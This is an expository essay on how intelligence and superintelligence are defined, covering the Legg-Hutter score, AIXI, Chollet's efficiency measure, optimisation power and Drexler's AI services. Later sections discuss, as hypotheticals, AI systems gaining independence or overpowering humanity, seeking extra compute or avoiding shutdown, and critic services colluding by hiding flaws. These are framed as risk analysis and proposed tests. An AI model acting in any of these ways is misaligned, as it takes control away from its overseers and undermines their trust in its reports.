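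Legg and Hutter have something like machine A in mind. They argue that Deep Blue would score below a learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. A learner that also remembers its previous moves scores higher, and one that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. They don't know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain processes sensory signals, so they wonder whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms in environments made of abstract symbols.

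### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Hutter defined AIXI before the score, which was developed from its equations. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. It needs no separate rule about when to experiment, because an experiment that is likely to lead to more reward later already has a high expected reward.

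No agent can beat AIXI's weighted average performance across all environments, but other agents can beat it in particular environments, for example by knowing in advance which one they are in.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every string. To be sure of finding the shortest program that produces a string, you would have to run every shorter program and see what it printed. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no method can identify all of them. A search that finds a short program therefore can't always confirm that it is the shortest. Even if K were known, working through all possible futures would take an impractical amount of computing. Programs that approximate AIXI exist, and some are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the simplest of these need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain.

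Genewein and colleagues define ASI, for working purposes, by comparison with groups of experts, but they also place AIXI at the far end of a continuum. A human-level AGI lies somewhere along it and an ASI much farther up, and increasingly powerful ASIs could approach AIXI without reaching it. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with a language model's design and training method, or to compare a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised model may do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set broadens.

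They also see a link to how companies train models today. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and AIXI's world model is an ideal compressor. Training a huge network on internet text could therefore roughly approximate part of AIXI, though planning would still need to be added. They take this as some reason to think present methods could lead to ASI, but say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. They also acknowledge that modern AI owes little to the theory in practice.

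The continuum supports the idea that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how far. Nobody has calculated the score of a person, a language model or a research institute, so the large gap in score that Genewein and colleagues expect between AGI and ASI is an assumption.

### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues state that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. One theoretical limit is on how much a system can learn from data. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, given the weights it assigns to them. No system can learn more from the same data by that standard, so even a superintelligence can't work out everything from a few observations.

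Physics also imposes limits. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between computers on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 0.04 seconds, even if it goes straight through the planet. A 3-gigahertz processor completes more than 120 million cycles in that time. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold.

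Matter and time limit what a system can do with its conclusions. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't be made in a finite space with finite energy, and the rest take time and materials to build. Some experiments, like the ten-year drug study, have to run in real time. Measurements have finite precision, and small errors in today's readings grow into large errors in a forecast of next month's weather.

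The last limits are mathematical. Some problems take an impractical number of steps however clever the program is. For instance, a program that plays perfectly on chessboards of every size needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. These limits apply to the worst case, and an approximate answer may take little computation, as chess engines show. Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's result about halting also show that there are problems no program can solve.

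Genewein and colleagues concede that none of this determines whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. The limits rule out a magical superintelligence, but most are so far above human ability that they hardly narrow the range of possible superintelligences.

### The choice of reference machine

The toy case illustrates the most serious objection to the score, which is that it depends on the choice of reference machine. Kolmogorov complexity, K, also varies with the machine, but the variation is limited. If a 100-bit program lets machine B run anything written for machine A, no string's K is more than 100 bits larger on B than on A. That difference is negligible for a string of a trillion bits. But the score weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a 100-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

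The choice of machine does limited harm in pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes on a computable sequence only by a constant. A predictor sees the correct answer after each guess, whatever it guessed, so it eventually recovers from a bad start. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and a bad start may stop it from ever taking the actions it would need to learn from.

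Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward after the first disobedience. If all the other environments together have about 1% of the weight, disobeying has an expected reward of less than 0.01, so AIXI obeys if the expected reward for obeying is higher than that. While it obeys, AIXI never sees evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the others until the rule is broken. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing.

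A similar trick can distort the score. If 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment where one first action earns the full reward and the other earns nothing, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well they play afterwards. An AIXI designed for an ordinary machine may score below 0.001. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

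Over all computable environments, every ranking of agents depends on the weights. One agent would rank above another under every set of weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A person has this kind of advantage over an octopus on the three abilities in the first table. Hutter had proved that no agent has it over AIXI, and for years this counted as one of AIXI's merits. Leike and Hutter later showed that no agent has it over any other agent either. For every policy, including doing nothing, they can construct an environment that rewards that policy and punishes a given rival.

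Defenders reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter had conceded that rankings can change with the machine, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Contrived machines might be excluded by requiring short translation programs to and from some ordinary machine. But a machine that penalizes agents for breaking a simple rule can pass this test. By Leike and Hutter's figures, an ordinary program needs only about ten extra bits to run on such a machine when the threshold for obedience is 1/1,024. Translating in the other direction mainly requires a description of the rule and the threshold, which is short if they are simple. The test also depends on having an ordinary machine to start from, and Müller tried and failed to identify the most natural machine mathematically.

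Another fix is to make the agent explore more. An agent that explores enough will approach the best possible results on any machine, in a weak sense. But it has to try actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous, which is a bad policy in a world where some mistakes can't be undone.

The objection shows that the score cannot rank agents without some human choice. People who agree on a reference machine can still use the score, just as people who agree on exam subjects can compare marks.

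### No free lunch and the choice of tasks

Another objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. They show that every learning or search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally. For example, if all continuations of a string of ones and zeros are equally likely, then even after a million ones in a row, the next digit is a one in exactly half of them, so guessing "one" does no better than guessing "zero". If this were the right way to average, no agent could be more intelligent than another.

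Legg and Hutter answer that they don't weight environments equally, so the theorems don't apply. This is correct, but their answer depends entirely on the assumption that simpler environments deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their aim of tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The best defence of the razor is that people have found a great many simple regularities in the world. But this evidence comes only from the world we live in, and it gives us little reason to weight one unfamiliar environment more than another.

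Most computable environments also matter to nobody. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's system starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, so it would drive better than AIXI, but it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Genewein and colleagues would let critics restrict the tasks to those of human interest, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They also suggest a softer restriction, which is to choose a reference machine on which familiar environments have short programs. Both versions require someone to decide what interests people, so a scale meant to be independent of humans would depend on human judgment.

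Majumdar (2026) generalises the point in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that "general intelligence" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. The Legg-Hutter score does specify how much each environment counts, but its weights are one choice among many.

Majumdar also argues that general intelligence is fragile. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to count as general, and it always fails at least one kind of task. Replacing 6% of the tasks with tasks of that kind would disqualify it. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can have this effect, but his proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, here 5%. A system with no failures in the original mix would still qualify after a change of 4%.

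He also concludes from Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that sorts all minds from non-minds, that no program can always tell from a system's code whether it has general intelligence. This holds if the systems and tasks are unrestricted, but an examiner with a finite list of tasks and a time limit can run the system on every task.

### Attempts to measure it

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the score into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, in roughly the proportions the formula requires, so a plain average over the sample applies the weighting without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran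 for too long. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested simple learning programs and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learned slowly. Small changes to the language used to write the environments, such as adding symbols or swapping the order of rewards and observations, had little effect on the results. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the choice of reference machine matters little, since all the variants were close relatives of one language. Legg and Veness also found that environment programs of fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, and they couldn't make sense of many that were 30 symbols long.

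A test related to the Legg-Hutter score has been applied to modern language models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents a new version of the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised in 1998. Test-takers continue a sequence, so the test leaves out the interaction that the Legg-Hutter score requires. The original version used letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and measured difficulty by Levin complexity, Kt. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, can be computed.

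In the new version, the reference machine is itself a small language model, and the programs are hints in English. One of his examples begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of an item is

Kt = smallest value of (cost of hint + log₂ of tokens used)

where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cost of a hint, in bits, is higher the less likely the model finds those words after seeing the sequence. If the cheapest hint that works costs 30 bits and the model needs 1,024 tokens to produce the continuation, the difficulty is 40 bits. An item also has to be fair, so Hernández-Orallo removes any sequence for which a rule of similar cost gives a different continuation.

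Of 151 items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Twelve models then took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). For the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate dropped from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190. The hardest items reached 380 bits. A model much weaker than those that failed these items could certify them because the examiner starts with the rule and only has to check it, while the models taking the test have to find it. The difficulty ratings are upper limits, because the search may have missed a hint that takes fewer bits, which would make the item easier than rated.

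The test also provides a small check on how much the choice of reference machine matters. With Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, GPT-5.6 Sol's two-thirds mark moved from 129 bits to 194. It came first with either Qwen model, but was nearly level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 when Phi-4 was the reference machine. The two weakest models came last every time. Each machine certified a different set of items, so chance may explain some of the changes. On this evidence, rankings hold across reference machines only when models differ widely in ability, which is less stability than Legg and Hutter hoped for among highly capable agents.

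### Chollet's measure of efficiency

The Legg-Hutter score measures an agent's results, regardless of how the agent gets them. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could score highly, and they don't consider this a flaw because it would still solve a huge range of problems. They also give no credit for using fewer resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

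The AI researcher François Chollet takes nearly the opposite view. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

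Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game equally unfamiliar to both, one drawing on 20 units of knowledge and practice and the other on 2,000. The first is a hundred times as intelligent by this measure, at least on that game. Most people make a similar judgement about two students who get the same mark, one after a week's study and the other after a year's.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to be new to everybody and to require only knowledge that people have almost from birth, such as elementary ideas about objects, number and geometry. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) observes that comparing machines with people in this way requires an explicit list of that core knowledge.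 If the list is incomplete, people will look more efficient than they are.

ARC measures efficiency only indirectly. Hernández-Orallo objects that the test does not use Chollet's mathematics; its designers make most of the puzzles by hand and judge their difficulty by how well people do. Several versions have become too easy for AI and needed replacing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. That comparison measures cost, and a system can be cheap to run after an enormous amount of training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

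The Legg-Hutter score and Chollet's measure both favour fast learners, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward on the Legg-Hutter score while it learns. But the Legg-Hutter score gives full credit for knowledge that an agent had at the start, which Chollet's measure counts against the agent. A system that had read everything ever written and could design better airliners than any firm might rank far above people on the Legg-Hutter score and below a bright child on Chollet's measure. A newly built machine that could master any subject from a single textbook would rank very high on Chollet's measure even while it had read nothing and could do almost nothing.

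Results seem a better guide than learning efficiency for defining superintelligence, since an airliner flies equally well however much its designer had read. Efficiency matters more when data is scarce. A machine that needs millions of examples to learn a skill will be of limited use against a disease with forty known patients, unless what it learned elsewhere applies.

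## Definitions built on the power to achieve goals

The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's results over environments that mostly exist only as hypothetical programs. Another group of definitions measures how strongly a system can push the real world towards the outcomes it prefers. Most of these definitions come from people who worry about losing control of AI, and who care less about a machine's test results than about whether anyone could stop it from achieving its goals.

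### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a number for this kind of steering. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the greater the power, which he measures in bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

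Suppose a robot wants ten coins on a table to lie heads up. The coins can lie in 1,024 ways, and only one is all heads, so the robot scores 10 bits if it succeeds. If it leaves one coin showing tails, 11 arrangements are at least as good (all heads, plus the ten with a single tail), and it scores about 6.5 bits. A robot that wanted all tails and got them would also score 10 bits, so the measure can compare systems with different goals.

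A good score can come from luck. A gambler who bets on one number on a roulette wheel with 37 pockets and wins scores 5.2 bits, although thinking could not have improved the odds. Repeating the measurement corrects for luck, because the gambler's average score will be no better than anyone else's.

Choosing how to count the outcomes is harder. If we count only the number of heads, there are eleven possible outcomes, from none to ten, and getting all heads is worth about 3.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can be the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. Suppose the coins come from a machine that leaves each one heads up nine times in ten. All ten would then be heads 35% of the time without the robot, so the robot's result is worth only 1.5 bits. This seems the fairest way to count, but outside simple cases nobody knows what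 would have happened without the system.

A goal that very few outcomes satisfy can also be easy to achieve. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader named Toby compared two ways of writing a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first task, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet a beginner can program a string of identical digits and few people can compose the song. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only guess at random, and that people find it easy because they immediately see a short program for it. That is true, but it means that the bits measure how rare the successful outcomes are rather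 than how much skill it takes to produce one.

The measure also requires knowing what the system wants. Any particular result of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so a hidden mind that wanted exactly that result would have exerted 30 bits. By the same reasoning, a rock would be enormously powerful if its goal were to lie where it is. Yudkowsky therefore attributes a goal only when doing so shortens the description of everything observed. Stating which thirty tosses the mind wanted takes as long as listing the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. If a coin always lands heads, saying so describes the tosses without mentioning a goal. Attributing a goal is useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there, as with a taxi driver who reaches the airport whichever roads are closed.

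### Power per unit of resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimisation power alone, so a system that can achieve goals only on a chessboard has little intelligence. He includes efficiency so that natural selection won't count as being as intelligent as people. He argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and as many trials as natural selection had would have made far better products.

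Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was naive. In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so their ratios are equal. But if each operation tests one random guess, a trillion guesses will produce a result worth about 40 bits, and two trillion will produce one worth about 41. The first mind is therefore doing no better than chance, while the second is doing far better. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ranking, in which one mind is above another if it does better with the same resources.

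He also accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal that practical methods approximate. A critic in *How to measure optimisation power* thinks the measure has little practical use and prefers Legg's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which researchers can at least run on a computer.

### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky later described a standard that doesn't require measurement in bits. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you if you can't systematically predict any real errors in its beliefs or plans.

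An agent with efficient beliefs can be wrong, but not in a direction you could have foreseen. A superintelligence won't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you could tell that its estimate was going to be 10% too high, it could use the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. In symbols,

𝔼[ true value − agent's estimate | everything you know ] = 0

Share prices come close to this. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that a large company's shares will move by 10% in the next month.

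An agent with efficient plans always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as it would by following the best plan you can think of. Arbital says that an ordinary chess player should regard a modern chess program this way. If the program makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to study the position may still find a real mistake.

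According to Arbital, an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost certainly be superintelligent. Efficiency requires no margin of superiority, since the agent only has to avoid doing worse than humans. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is efficient at that game, although any careful child can draw with it. The standard is demanding because it allows no exceptions. A machine that was much better at some tasks than others would fail if anybody could see a better way to do even one of them.

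Companies also fail this test, because investors can sometimes see a better plan than the one a company is following. A company's share price often jumps when the company dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Failing the test is a better reason not to call companies superintelligent than Bostrom's, which was that nobody can hold a conversation with one.

A commenter on the Arbital page objected that little of interest happens at this threshold. A system could transform the economy, or be very dangerous, while people could still outdo it at some things. The reply was that enough cognitive power would plausibly produce efficiency, and that the concept rules out a common kind of bad prediction. It is probably wrong to predict that a very capable AI will pursue its goal by a method that a human can improve on after five minutes' thought. The objection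 and the reply both seem right, so efficiency is more useful for reasoning about an extreme case than for deciding when to start worrying.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither works like a brain.

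Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey, and its reward is the probability it gave to the true outcome. Honest answers score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8 on average, so the AI learns to exaggerate. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, honest answers get the highest average score. Using base 2, they average −0.72, while a claim of 99% for blue averages −1.34 and a claim of 100% brings an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong. Minds that have the same information and score well will therefore make similar predictions.

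Steering differs from prediction because no goal is correct for every mind. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled. As developers make an AI more capable, its predictions become more accurate, but nothing in that process makes it aim for what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the reason superintelligence is so dangerous.

By this account, a superintelligence is a machine that predicts and steers far better than people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, requires a superintelligence to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Military ability implies an opponent, and the definitions of Good and Bostrom don't mention one.

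Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, regardless of how real systems behave. But it is possible to understand or predict something without controlling it, as an economist can with a market and Google Maps does with traffic.

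Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good prediction requires steering. To predict how matter behaves, a system may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. But this doesn't show that a good predictor must steer the outside world over long periods, which is the source of the danger they describe. A weather program could steer its own calculations, by skilfully choosing which simulation to run next, without having any preference about the weather. Whether very good predictors will steer the outside world over long periods depends on how people build and train them, and we can't infer it from the definition.

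### Overwhelming superintelligence

In an online debate around January 2026, a writer on AI risk proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humanity as a whole. People had begun to call systems superintelligent for being very good at some coding tasks, even if those systems lost focus on other coding tasks. The writer thought it easier to give the extreme case a separate, clumsy name than to defend the stricter meaning of a word that everybody wanted to use.

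The distinction also affects how dangerous a system is. People might be able to build and control an AI that is only somewhat smarter than any one person. An overwhelming superintelligence could outplan all of us together, and it would carry any small mismatch between its goals and ours to an extreme. The writer still worried about moderately superintelligent AIs, because large numbers of them could gradually gain power or build an overwhelming one.

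Some commenters wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for the extreme case. One pointed out that nobody called Deep Blue a superintelligence, and another said that Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest man. A more serious objection was that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. An AI that wasn't vastly smarter than people could still overwhelm them if they had prepared badly. Humanity also seldom acts together, so an AI might only have to defeat the people who opposed it. The writer agreed that there are several ways to be overwhelmed, and that a sturdier civilisation would be harder to overwhelm.

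Another commenter wanted to separate AIs that nobody could control from AIs that could build such an uncontrollable AI within months or years. The second kind would need a lot of computing power, and people could try to keep it from getting any. It is also unclear what counts as one AI. If a million copies coordinate closely, it may be right to count them as a single system, like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. The most cautious comparison would then be between all the machines together and the share of human intelligence that people can coordinate.

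Other commenters proposed thresholds that don't refer to superintelligence, such as the ability to take over or the ability to become independent, meaning to keep running and pursue goals without further help from people. How clever a machine must be to become independent depends on its surroundings. With today's internet, it might earn money online and order computer parts by post, but with the technology of the 1800s it would have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer. In the US Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill also addresses who can overpower whom, in its clause on disempowerment.

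### Drexler's services

All of these definitions assume a system with goals, but the engineer Eric Drexler thinks superhuman ability could arrive without such a system. Bostrom had asked readers to picture human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replies that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. If he is right, Yudkowsky's sphere of minds-in-general leaves out most of the intelligent systems engineers could build.

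Drexler describes AI as a set of services, each of which performs a bounded task for a client. His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, and it would have no reason to have goals beyond finishing the text. Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to produce new services on demand, which is itself a service. Some programs would propose designs, others would criticise or test them, and people would choose what to build. AI could then speed up its own development without any single program rewriting itself.

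He argues that the usual definitions treat learning and competence as the same thing. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. These abilities go together in people, but an AI company can train a system on the experience of thousands of copies and then release a version that never changes. That version could do superhuman work without learning anything from it.

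Drexler also disputes that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Engineers who optimise a car for racing end up with one that can't carry forty passengers. If developers optimise a translator for quality and low cost, they will remove any capacity for planning that doesn't improve its translations. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who measures how much a system optimises the world, while Drexler is describing how much developers optimise the system. Developers can optimise a system heavily in order to limit its effect on the world. But if the task is to make as much money as possible, the same process will favour a system that plans far ahead, and Drexler acknowledges that such systems are a particularly difficult problem.

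Yudkowsky and Soares support their division of minds into beliefs and goals with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem is that anything which pursues some outcomes over others must either waste opportunities or behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler replies that even a program that does nothing, or acts only once, trivially meets the theorem's conditions. He adds that a collection of systems that each meet them needn't maximise anything as a whole. For example, a client would want one service to try to get a design approved and another to try to find fault with it.

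A superintelligence must be an agent if we define it by its power to achieve its own goals, but not if we define it by what it can do for people. Suppose a pool of services can design airliners, prove theorems and run a company better than any group of experts. It would meet DeepMind's definition, which specifies only results. But we would need a ranking of outcomes to calculate its optimisation power, and the pool has none of its own. Each client supplies a ranking for each job, and two clients may want opposite things. Drexler himself warns against equating even a complete set of superhuman services with "superintelligence" as people usually imagine it.

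He doesn't claim that services are safe. He sees no sharp boundary between them and what he calls AGI agents, meaning single, self-improving systems with their own goals. Services could help someone build such an agent, and he expects someone to do so unless others prevent it. Services that interact closely might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He claims that companies and armies would gain little from building an agent deliberately, since they could already buy the same work as services.

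Drexler has since restated this position for the era of language models in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, and summarised it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". A commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* complained that this slogan is obscure and doesn't support the further claim that superhuman systems needn't be agents. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the argument for the further claim is in the 2019 report and rests on examples of tasks with a clear end, such as translation.

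### Evidence that would decide between agents and services

Drexler's forecast depends on whether a group of bounded services, with people making the main decisions, can do long projects about as well and as cheaply as a single autonomous agent. If it can, buyers have little reason to prefer the agent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* includes among his later ideas the claim that small models working together could beat large ones on narrow tasks. That would help his case, but a project such as turning round a failing company is a harder test, because nobody can divide it into narrow tasks beforehand. If each decision depends on everything learned so far, splitting the work may lose too much of that knowledge, and competition would favour the agent.

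Selling AI agents wouldn't by itself refute him, because he counts agents with limited tasks as one kind of service. It would count against his view if systems trained for limited tasks pursued anything beyond them. Researchers could test for this by giving such a system chances to gain extra computing power or avoid being switched off, when neither would help with its task, and seeing whether it takes them.

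Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals suggests a test for whole groups of services. Suppose a group keeps producing a result that no client requested, such as more computing power for itself. Engineers block the route it used, and the same result comes about by another. After several rounds, the shortest description of the group would be that it has a goal. The engineers could also plant a flaw in a design and check whether the services meant to criticise it report the flaw. If the critics regularly stayed silent when silence helped the designers, Drexler's safeguard of rival services would have failed.

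### Resources, access and opponents

The main objection to defining intelligence by power is that power also depends on things other than intelligence. Hanson raised it in 2008, when he asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. A reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of clever engineers. But in that case the intelligence belongs to the engineers, and an unintelligent person who inherited money could buy the same phone.

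How often a chess engine wins depends on its pieces and its opponent as well as its intelligence. Leela is equally intelligent with or without one of its rooks, but it wins far more often with all its pieces. Stockfish, another engine, reliably beats any human but can't reliably beat an identical copy of itself.

The "superpowers" in Bostrom's 2014 book also depend on opponents. An agent has a superpower in an area such as strategy, hacking or persuasion only if its abilities there substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler separates these from supercapabilities, which are abilities enormous by present standards. A superintelligence would certainly have supercapabilities, but whether it had superpowers would depend on everyone else's abilities. Drexler thinks that people could use superhuman services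 to strengthen their defences before any dangerous agent appeared. They could have rival teams of AI systems attack and repair the defences in advance, and give the defenders far more computers and sensors than an attacker could get. This requires a head start and agreement on who runs the surveillance, a political question that Drexler sets aside.

The world also limits what intellect can achieve. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* arranged games by how much skill can influence them, from fair roulette, where skill is useless, through blackjack to chess. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Lawrence, who argues that the rapid growth of uncertainty in forecasts also limits intelligence. This is less of an obstacle to a machine that can correct its course than to one that must plan everything in advance. A driver, for example, can stay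 on the road without predicting each gust of wind.

The objection is right that power depends on more than intellect, but a clever system can use its intellect to get resources, as the machine that earns money online does. A fair comparison of two minds would therefore give them the same money, tools and opponents at the start and let them keep whatever they gained. But someone judging whether a particular machine is dangerous needs to know its actual circumstances, including who can switch it off. A machine that could overpower humanity with a year of internet access and no organised resistance might be unable to do so from a sealed room, so whether its power is "overwhelming" can depend on where it is.

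## Whether intelligence forms a single scale

The definitions so far all place a superintelligence above people, whether they measure in percentiles, rewards or bits. Some critics answer that minds have no general level of intelligence, so a machine can't have a higher one than people do. The dispute is partly about logic, since it isn't obvious how to rank things that differ in many ways, and partly about evidence on whether abilities rise and fall together, which would make ranking much easier.

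### Kelly's case against the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the idea of a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thinks people imagine intelligence as being like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and then to a superintelligence. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. He prefers a chart that puts all living species on the rim of a disc, because each has an equally long line of ancestors. Kelly challenges anyone to rank animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways.

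Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people do, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He points out that two hundred years of industry have produced machines that run faster and lift more than any person, but none that beats an average person at every physical task. His list of imaginary minds, *A Taxonomy of Minds*, starts from the same limit on what engineers can optimise.

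The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, but compares it to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major league centre fielder is still far better at the position than Felten, because each beats him at every one of these skills.

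A small example shows where each of them is right. Suppose a person and two machines take four tests, each marked out of 100.

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Writing programs | 60 | 90 | 99 |
| Judging people's moods | 80 | 50 | 82 |
| Repairing a sink | 70 | 40 | 71 |

The person and Machine A each win two tests. If all four count equally, the machine leads by 67.5 to 65. If theorems and programs together count for 40% and the other two tests for 60%, the person leads by 67 to 63. They tie when theorems and programs carry about 46% of the weight. Kelly's objection applies here, as it does to the calculator and the octopus, because we can't determine from the scores which weights are correct.

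Machine B has a jagged profile too, with an enormous lead on two tests and a tiny one on the others. But it beats the person on all four, so it ranks higher under any weights. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning here, and Felten is right that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow.

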